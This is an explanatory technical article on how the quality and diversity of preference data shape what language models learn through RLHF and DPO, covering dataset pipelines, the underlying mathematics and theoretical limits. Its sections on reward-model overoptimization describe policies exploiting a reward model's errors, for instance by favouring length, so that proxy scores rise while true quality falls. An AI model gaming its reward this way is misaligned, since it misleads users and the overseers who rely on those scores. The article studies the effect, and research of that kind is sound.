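# How the quality and diversity of preference data affect what preference-trained language models learn

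## What is preference data, and how does a model learn from it?

A large language model is first trained to predict text in a very large collection of documents. This pretraining gives it broad knowledge of language and the world, but the model does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because documents often do. Developers therefore train it further. In one common method, they collect prompts, obtain two or more responses to each, record which response is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the better ones more probable. The recorded comparisons are preference data. What the model learns depends on which prompts the developers chose, where the responses came from, and how sound the judgements were.

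Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). To compare two responses, a person only has to recognise the better one, not write a good one as SFT requires. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Many developers now add a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, but preference data remain useful for qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as clarity or tone.

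### The parts of a dataset

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) divides the production of this data into three steps. First, a generator, usually another language model, writes candidate responses. An evaluator then judges them, and the developers convert the judgements into a format for training, most often pairs. The first step limits the other two, because an evaluator cannot choose a behaviour that no candidate shows.

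Quality and diversity mean different things for each part of the pair. A good prompt is clear, resembles what users ask, and leaves room for one response to be better than another. A diverse set of prompts spans many tasks, subjects and levels of difficulty.

The quality of responses can mean how good each one is by itself, or how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, which researchers call the quality gap or delta. Two poor responses can still have a large gap between them. Diversity is how much the candidate responses differ from one another. A related property, coverage, is the extent to which the candidates include the responses a good model would give.

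A good label marks the better response. Label noise consists of pairs in which the worse response is marked as better. Even correct labels can create a spurious feature, which predicts the label without making a response better. Length becomes one if the longer response is preferred in most pairs. Label diversity concerns whose judgement the labels record, since two people can disagree about a pair without either being wrong.

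### One pipeline from start to finish

Few developers publish their whole procedure. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. With *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), it released a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, along with the data and code. The preference dataset for the 8-billion-parameter version contains 271,409 pairs.

They began with prompts, about 116,000 of which came from the preceding SFT stage. Another 65,530 were ordinary instructions to which the team had added a constraint, such as a word limit. About 28,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and 41,635 from an earlier preference dataset, UltraFeedback. The team wrote the remaining 19,890 with the help of language models, to give the model practice in following instructions precisely.

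For each prompt in the main pipeline, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families, and each wrote a response. OpenAI's GPT-4o then served as the judge model, standing in for a human evaluator. It rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. In some of these pairs, one response came from the model about to be trained (the on-policy case).

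Suppose the four averages are 4.75, 4.25, 3.5 and 2. The response with 4.75 is the chosen one, but the rejected one may be nearly as good (4.25) or much worse (2), and the pair does not record which. The procedure reduces sixteen ratings to a record of which of two responses scored higher.

The 19,890 purpose-made pairs needed no ratings. The developers started with a prompt that had several constraints and a response that met them, then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to relax one constraint. A response to the rewritten prompt breaks the original instruction, so it could serve as the rejected response. The developers therefore know in advance what separates the two responses, which they can't tell from GPT-4o's average ratings.

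*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) puts the cost of the GPT-4o ratings at about $10,000. A somewhat cheaper judge might have been good enough. The Tülu team had five judge models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. All five judges were strong models, though, and the test could not reveal errors they share.

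For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score all four on the same four aspects. They included several sizes of the same model family so that a given style would appear in both good and bad responses. If one family wrote all the best responses, its style would become a spurious feature, and a model could learn the style without learning what makes a response good.

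They also scored the four responses together in a single request to keep the standard consistent. Reward models trained partly on these scores agreed with human choices in a separate question-answering dataset 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a version that used one overall score per response. On three other datasets, the two versions were about equal. The overall scores came from separate requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the higher agreement came from scoring finer aspects or from scoring the responses together.

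### Paying people to compare

The older way to collect preference data is to pay people to compare responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a worker converses with a model, reads two responses and rates their preference on a scale, often with five or eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a choice between A and B before training.

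The workers usually work for a specialised vendor. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. A typical contract then runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

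Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while data from judge models are low-noise and high-bias. Scattered human mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but a judge model repeats its mistake in every pair of the same kind, so the model being trained learns it as if it were part of the task. Human data are low-bias only by comparison, since Lambert also lists flattery and long-windedness among the things that human evaluators tend to favour.

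Outsiders know little about how large companies collect and use preference data, and they don't know what mix of human and AI labels the leading commercial models were trained on. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data; the largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. New projects often use judge models instead of human data, as Tülu 3 did.

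### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a fact about two responses, whereas training needs a quantity to increase. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of an evaluator choosing y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

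Here exp is the exponential function and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. Pairs can therefore establish that one response is better than another without establishing that either is good.

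A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a score instead of text. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the dataset, where r is the model's score, x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. This loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

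In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides the training of the language model itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it π; π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E stands for the average over prompts in the dataset and over responses that the policy generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the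 penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Beta decides how sharply. If one response scores 1 point more than another, a beta of 1 multiplies its relative odds by 2.7, and a beta of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

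### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible responses. The insight of Rafailov and colleagues was that nobody needs to. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model, and it gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

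loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) ).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implied reward, equal to beta times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Their difference is the margin. DPO thus fits a reward model and a policy in one step, without a separate scoring model and without having the policy generate responses during training. SFT on the same data would minimise −log π(y_c | x), which makes the chosen response more probable but does not use the rejected one.

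For a single pair with beta at 0.1, the policy and reference model are identical before training, so the margin is 0, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the implied rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The margin is now 1, the predicted chance is 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. The rise of 5 makes the whole chosen response about 148 times as probable as before, which averages about 2.5% more probability per token if the response is 200 tokens long.

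The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by beta times σ(−margin). The second factor is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.27 if the margin reaches 1, and rises to 0.73 if the margin drops to −1, where the model has the pair in the wrong order. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders against their labels, including any whose label is wrong.

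The loss depends only on the margin, so it doesn't determine where the two probabilities end up. If the chosen response had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 15, the margin would again be 1 and the loss again 0.31. Lambert describes both probabilities falling in practice during DPO, with the rejected one falling further. The two responses often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair. Some researchers suspect that it goes to behaviour the dataset never addressed, though Lambert considers the practical effect poorly understood.

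DPO has become the main preference-training method in open research, largely because it takes little compute. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine. RLHF with the standard algorithm, PPO, took about 28 hours on two machines and had a slightly lower average score, though they had not tuned the reward model. For Tülu 3, they chose a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that a long response does not gain a larger margin merely by being long. They set beta to 5, which for a 50-token response is equivalent to the 0.1 in the example above, since 5/50 = 0.1.

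Results also depend heavily on the training settings. On the same UltraFeedback pairs, the length-normalised variant produced average scores from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on beta, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The SFT model scored 55.7 before this training. The same data could therefore improve the model slightly or make it much worse, so a comparison of two datasets at a single setting may be misleading.

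### How researchers measure the result

The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, shows how much the verdict can depend on the test. These are its scores before and after DPO, as Lambert and colleagues report them:

| Benchmark | How it scores a response | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | A judge model compares it with a baseline model's response | 30.4 | 49.8 |
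| IFEval | A program checks explicit constraints | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | The final number must match the known answer | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | The final answer must match the known answer | 63.4 | 59.9 |

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline responses and judges the comparisons, and a model's score is the expected percentage of comparisons it wins. In early versions, longer answers could easily inflate the score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that one model scored 22.9 when told to be concise and 64.3 when told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With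 this correction, the same manipulation moved the score only between 41.9 and 51.6, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction adjusts only for length, so other stylistic biases, such as a bias towards lists, remain. Tülu 3's evaluation is also somewhat circular, because one GPT-4 model labelled the training data and another graded the test. Part of the increase from 30.4 to 49.8 may come from training the model to produce what GPT-4 models rate highly.

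IFEval uses a program rather than a judge to check responses. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The program checks only whether a response follows these instructions, so a dull or false response can pass. Models can also become specialised in so few types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a successor named IFBench with new constraints, reports that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and generalise poorly to others. Tülu 3 is at risk of this because 65,530 of its prompts, about a quarter of its pairs, have added constraints from IFEval's list.

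The mathematics benchmarks have known answers, so scoring them requires no subjective judgement. However, a correct result reached by bad reasoning still gets full marks, and a model that starts at 93.6 on GSM8K has little room to improve. Different kinds of benchmark can also give different results. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on SFT data, careful selection improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but IFEval scores were still higher with the full, unselected dataset. The four benchmarks in the table usually score only one response per prompt, so they don't penalize a model that lacks diversity and gives everyone the same answer.

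Researchers often evaluate reward models directly, rather than through a policy, by measuring accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct response and three faulty ones, so random guessing yields 25% accuracy. Another set contains prompts with many correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores some correct answers higher than others.

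High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. The newer benchmark does better, as its scores track how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses and give some guidance for RLHF. But Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can still give poor results in RLHF if it and the policy come from different base models. Unlike a benchmark, which uses fixed responses, RLHF has the policy keep generating new ones and moves it towards whatever the reward model overrates.

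## Why can the data limit what training achieves?

A preference dataset can limit what a model learns even if every label is correct. The dataset may lack good responses, and a reward model fitted to it may inaccurately score responses unlike those it contains. Because a label records which response won but not by how much, training may also give a trivial improvement the same weight as an important one. Researchers have proved theorems about all three problems, and how much each theorem matters in practice depends mostly on its assumptions.

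### Good responses that nobody compared

DPO works by comparing a chosen response with a rejected one, so one might doubt that it can teach a model any response that appears in neither role. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, turned this doubt into a theorem. Suppose y_h is an excellent response to a prompt x, but the process that produces the pairs never generates it. Then, by their Theorem 4.1, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged:

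π_{t+1}(y_h | x) = π_t(y_h | x),

where π_t is the policy after t steps. However small the loss becomes, the excellent response is no more likely than before.

The proof assumes that training can change the log-ratio of each response, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), independently of the others. The loss for a pair contains only two log-ratios, so training on that pair leaves the others unchanged. But a language model's probabilities must sum to 1, so one cannot rise unless another falls. The model also computes all of them from the same parameters, so a training step that changes one usually changes many.

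The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 is enough by itself to make the equation fail. Language models use a softmax to turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Each option's weight is e raised to the power of its logit, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Models do this one token at a time, but this example uses whole responses to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data compare only A and B. One update adds 1 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's.

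| Response | Probability before | Weight after the update | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.50 × 2.72 = 1.36 | 0.81 |
| B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.37 = 0.11 | 0.07 |
| C (never compared) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Nobody has judged C, yet its probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12. The same update would have raised it from 0.20 to 0.27 if A had started at 0.1 and B at 0.7.

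So the theorem does not hold for the probabilities of a real model, but a weaker version does. The update does not depend on how good C is. If C were two responses, one excellent and one gibberish, each would lose 40% of its probability, so the excellent one would not become more likely relative to the gibberish.

Under the same simplification, Pan and colleagues show that the probability of a response that does appear in the data rises if it beats its rivals more often than the current model predicts, and falls if it beats them less often (Proposition 4.2). For example, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons loses probability if the model predicts 73%, so including a good response in the data does not guarantee that every training step will favour it. Pan and colleagues also argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well DPO can perform, though other researchers dispute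 this.

### How much must the data cover?

Real datasets leave out nearly all possible responses, so in practice we need to know how much they must include. Reinforcement learning theorists measure coverage with concentrability, the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x), where π is a policy and μ is the source of the data. A small value means that any response the policy might produce also appears reasonably often in the data. The value is infinite if the policy can produce a response that the source never does.

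Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used this measure to compare DPO with RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*. They call DPO offline because it learns only from a fixed set of pairs, and RLHF online because the policy generates new responses during training. Their analysis assumes the reference model generated the responses in the dataset.

Their strongest condition is global coverage, which requires a single bound C on the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for every possible policy. For any response, some policy always gives that response, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implied reward on the data. But C is enormous for language. A 200-token response in which each token has a probability of one half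 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so C would have to be at least 10⁶⁰, making the guarantee too loose to be useful.

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. The reference model produces only the first two, so the data contain no information about the third. Suppose DPO has learned almost perfectly, and its implied rewards for the first two responses are each too low by only 0.01. With beta at 0.1, this error multiplies each probability by exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.90. The two probabilities should sum to 1 but now sum to about 0.90, so the remaining 10% goes to the third response, which may be arbitrarily bad. Because the reference model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

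This proves that such a policy fits the data, but not that training would find it. The divergence is also infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. In a real model it would be finite, though it could be very large.

RLHF needs less because of where it measures drift. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset, so probability can leak elsewhere without adding to the loss. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which means that drift in any direction costs something. The reference model itself is one of the policies that RLHF could choose, and its KL is zero. The trained policy must do at least as well, so beta times its KL cannot exceed the amount by which its average score beats the reference model's. If all scores lie between −R and R, that amount is at most 2R, and therefore

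KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

With scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the limit is 20. The data then only need to cover policies within that distance of the reference model. Song and colleagues call this weaker condition local or partial coverage. In the example with three responses, RLHF gives the third one no probability.

This argument assumes that reward scores are bounded. RLHF would also fail if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, but developers commonly clip or normalise scores, so the assumption is reasonable. A more serious weakness is that partial coverage can still involve a very large constant, because a policy with a modest average divergence may make a few responses far more probable. Theorists have shown that covering only the best policy can be enough if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it assumes low rewards where data are scarce. The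 known algorithm of this kind requires too much computation to run on language models.

The best policy here is the one that maximises the RLHF objective, and it gives no probability to responses the reference model would never produce. RLHF has the advantage of avoiding bad responses outside the data, but it does not discover good ones there.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding only a KL penalty to DPO, computed on unlabelled responses that the model generates during training. They called this method HyPO. When 2.8-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 49 compared with 69 for DPO. So part of DPO's disadvantage comes from drift that it does not measure. HyPO still won less often than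 RLHF with PPO, which suggests that coverage is not the whole explanation.

Later theoretical work studies exploration as a way to escape the reference model's limits. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes XPO, a version of DPO that deliberately tries responses whose value is uncertain. These new responses still have to be labeled, but the amount of data XPO needs depends on the best coverage any data source could offer rather than on the reference model's coverage, which may be poor.

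### What generalisation changes

The arithmetic with A, B and C treated responses as unrelated. A neural network represents responses through shared features, so a comparison between two of them can also affect a third that resembles them. This helps only if the shared features correlate with quality.

Song and colleagues illustrate the helpful case with three responses. One consists entirely of a first feature, another entirely of a second, and the third is half of each. If the first feature is worth 1 point and the second 10, the rewards are 1, 10 and 5.5. The data compare only the responses worth 1 and 5.5. (The paper prints the two feature values the other way round, which would make the response missing from the data the worst one.) A model can infer from these comparisons that the second feature is valuable, and therefore that a response with more of it would be better still. If all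 three responses start with a probability of one third and beta is 1, the ideal policy assigns about 99% to the response missing from the data, 1% to the mixed response and 0.01% to the response with only the first feature.

DPO may therefore be working correctly when it lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response. If both responses are mediocre and the model has correctly learned what a better one would look like, both probabilities should fall.

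They also simulated the idea with 100 responses, described by 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, yet both DPO and reinforcement learning raised its probability and lowered that of the preferred responses in the data. A second simulation removed the shared features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of them outside the data. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about which of them were good.

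Language models have many shared features, so Theorem 4.1 is too pessimistic about them. But a model may learn features other than the ones people value. If chosen responses tend to be longer, a model may learn to favour still longer ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this extrapolation on simple features like length is stronger in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference model during training. Generalisation can therefore make up for a good response missing from the data, or lead the model to a bad one that the data never ruled out.

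### Why optimising an imperfect reward backfires

Many different rules can agree on the preference pairs in a dataset but disagree about other responses, so the data may not determine which rule a reward model learns. Suppose the responses in the data run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are mostly more complete. "Longer is better" and "more complete is better" then predict almost the same labels. The two rules would score a repetitive 2,000-word answer differently, but the data contain no such answer to show which rule is right.

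These errors may be rare and small on ordinary responses, but optimisation searches for responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones.

In the simplest version of this effect, a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both with a normal distribution. A response that scores s points above average is then better than average by

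s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a lead of 4 points in the score corresponds to an average lead of 2 in quality. That is disappointing, but it does no harm, since a higher score still means higher quality. For optimisation to make responses worse, the errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the data, as they do with the padded answer.

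Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

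The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes how fast the policy improves at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, the gain is greatest at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

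More preference data raised the peak gold reward and delayed its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The finding fits the theory of coverage, in which the penalty limits how far a policy can go wrong but adds no information about which changes to the policy are right.

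Researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data. It also describes work in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed the decline, though with smaller gains each round.

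Policy size seems to matter more in DPO-type methods than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. With DPO-type methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion one, according to the review of earlier work in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). This is probably because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

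The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No method can then improve the average reward by more than

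σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and since the rewards are independent, the expected reward of any other response is just the average. At best, the policy can pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. Under these assumptions, a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by less than 40%. The formula also implies that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

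In experiments, neural networks closely followed the shape of the formula, even though they can generalise between responses and the formula's assumption of independent rewards rules this out. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact form. The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, the researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also did not train policies or use human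 labels.

Labeling preference data with a more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used each to label new pairs of stories from a policy during DPO. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

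Training raised the accuracy of one reasoning judge, with 4 billion parameters, from 60% to 83% on human stories. The policy that learned from this judge rose to an Elo rating of 803 under the gold model, then dropped to 501. At that step, a policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542. These ratings rely on the gold model's judgement of machine-written stories, which nobody had checked against human readers, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the first result agrees with evidence from reward-model benchmarks that high accuracy on fixed responses does not guarantee a good policy.

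### What a ranking leaves out

Wider coverage and better reward models would ease the problems described so far. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that another problem would remain even with infinitely many comparisons, no labelling errors, and new responses on demand.

They picture a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, which they call circuits. In this picture, training after pretraining only changes which queries the model sends to which strategy, and does not create new strategies. Their argument borrows from voting theory, with the queries as voters and the strategies as candidates. The table gives one version of their opening example, with numbers for how useful each strategy's answer would be.

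| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

Suppose the model cannot tell the three queries apart and must use one strategy for all of them. C is the best choice, although it never comes first. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF in this situation acts like the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF selects A.

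No other way of counting the rankings would solve this. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. A method that uses only rankings has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The general result is that, for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some set of usefulness values for which the trained model does worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Rankings can therefore fail to identify even a roughly optimal policy.

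The theorem's main assumption is that there are far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations, so the model has to treat many different queries alike. If it could recognise each query in the table, it would use A for the first two and B for the third, and the rankings would be enough. Rankings fall short only when improving the answer to one query makes the answer to another worse, which does happen in practice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports a DPO run in which the average loss fell, but 27% of the 100 validation examples ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that bad cases exist but not how often developers meet them.

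Real labels are noisy, and the noise can show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, how often evaluators choose one response over another reveals the difference between the two scores, which is what a developer needs to weigh one query against another. Zhao and colleagues accept this, but only if people's choices follow that formula. In another version of Bradley-Terry, the chance of choosing a response is its usefulness divided by the combined usefulness of both responses. The choices then reveal only ratios, so a developer could learn that one answer is twice as useful as another without knowing whether the values are 2 and 1 or 0.02 and 0.01. In that version, the possible loss is even greater and grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

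Whitfill and Slocum add a reason to doubt the usual formula. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice frequencies are almost equal even though the medical choice matters more. They also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of a given pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. This second point is weaker, since a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs.

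Zhao and colleagues think the problem is worst for reasoning. Many models that are good at mathematics backtrack, which means they stop, go back over a step and try another route, often when nothing was wrong. If backtracking corrected 10 answers in 100 and only lengthened the other 90, evaluators would prefer the direct answer 90 times and the backtracking answer 10 times. A model that cannot tell in advance which questions need backtracking would learn to answer directly, and would get 10 more questions wrong in every 100.

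One test of whether evaluators penalise backtracking used 50 questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the evaluator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The test had no human evaluators, and since both answers were always correct, it covers only cases in which backtracking is unnecessary. Even so, the result offers one explanation of why developers had more success teaching reasoning with answers that a program can check.

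They propose collecting a few scores along with the rankings. An evaluator might flag an especially bad response, or state how much better one response is than another. A result from voting theory shows that the loss stays within a constant factor, however many strategies there are, if the number of scores is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. They also suggest telling evaluators to declare a tie unless one response is clearly better, which would work for tasks where success is close to all or nothing. Making such scores reliable remains an open problem.

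Some datasets already contain part of this information as graded ratings, which developers commonly reduce to a binary choice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) keeps the grades and trains a reward model that learns how large a difference in reward each grade represents. But grades are still only ordered categories, and "much better" may mean far more for medical advice than for a poem.

Whitfill and Slocum tried money as a common scale. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five evaluators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between them. In one experiment, evaluators also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Across 401 such cases, a version of DPO that used the stated amounts led to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3%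 for ordinary DPO. Rankings alone were therefore enough in most cases, but in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, using the amounts led to the preferred model 92% of the time.

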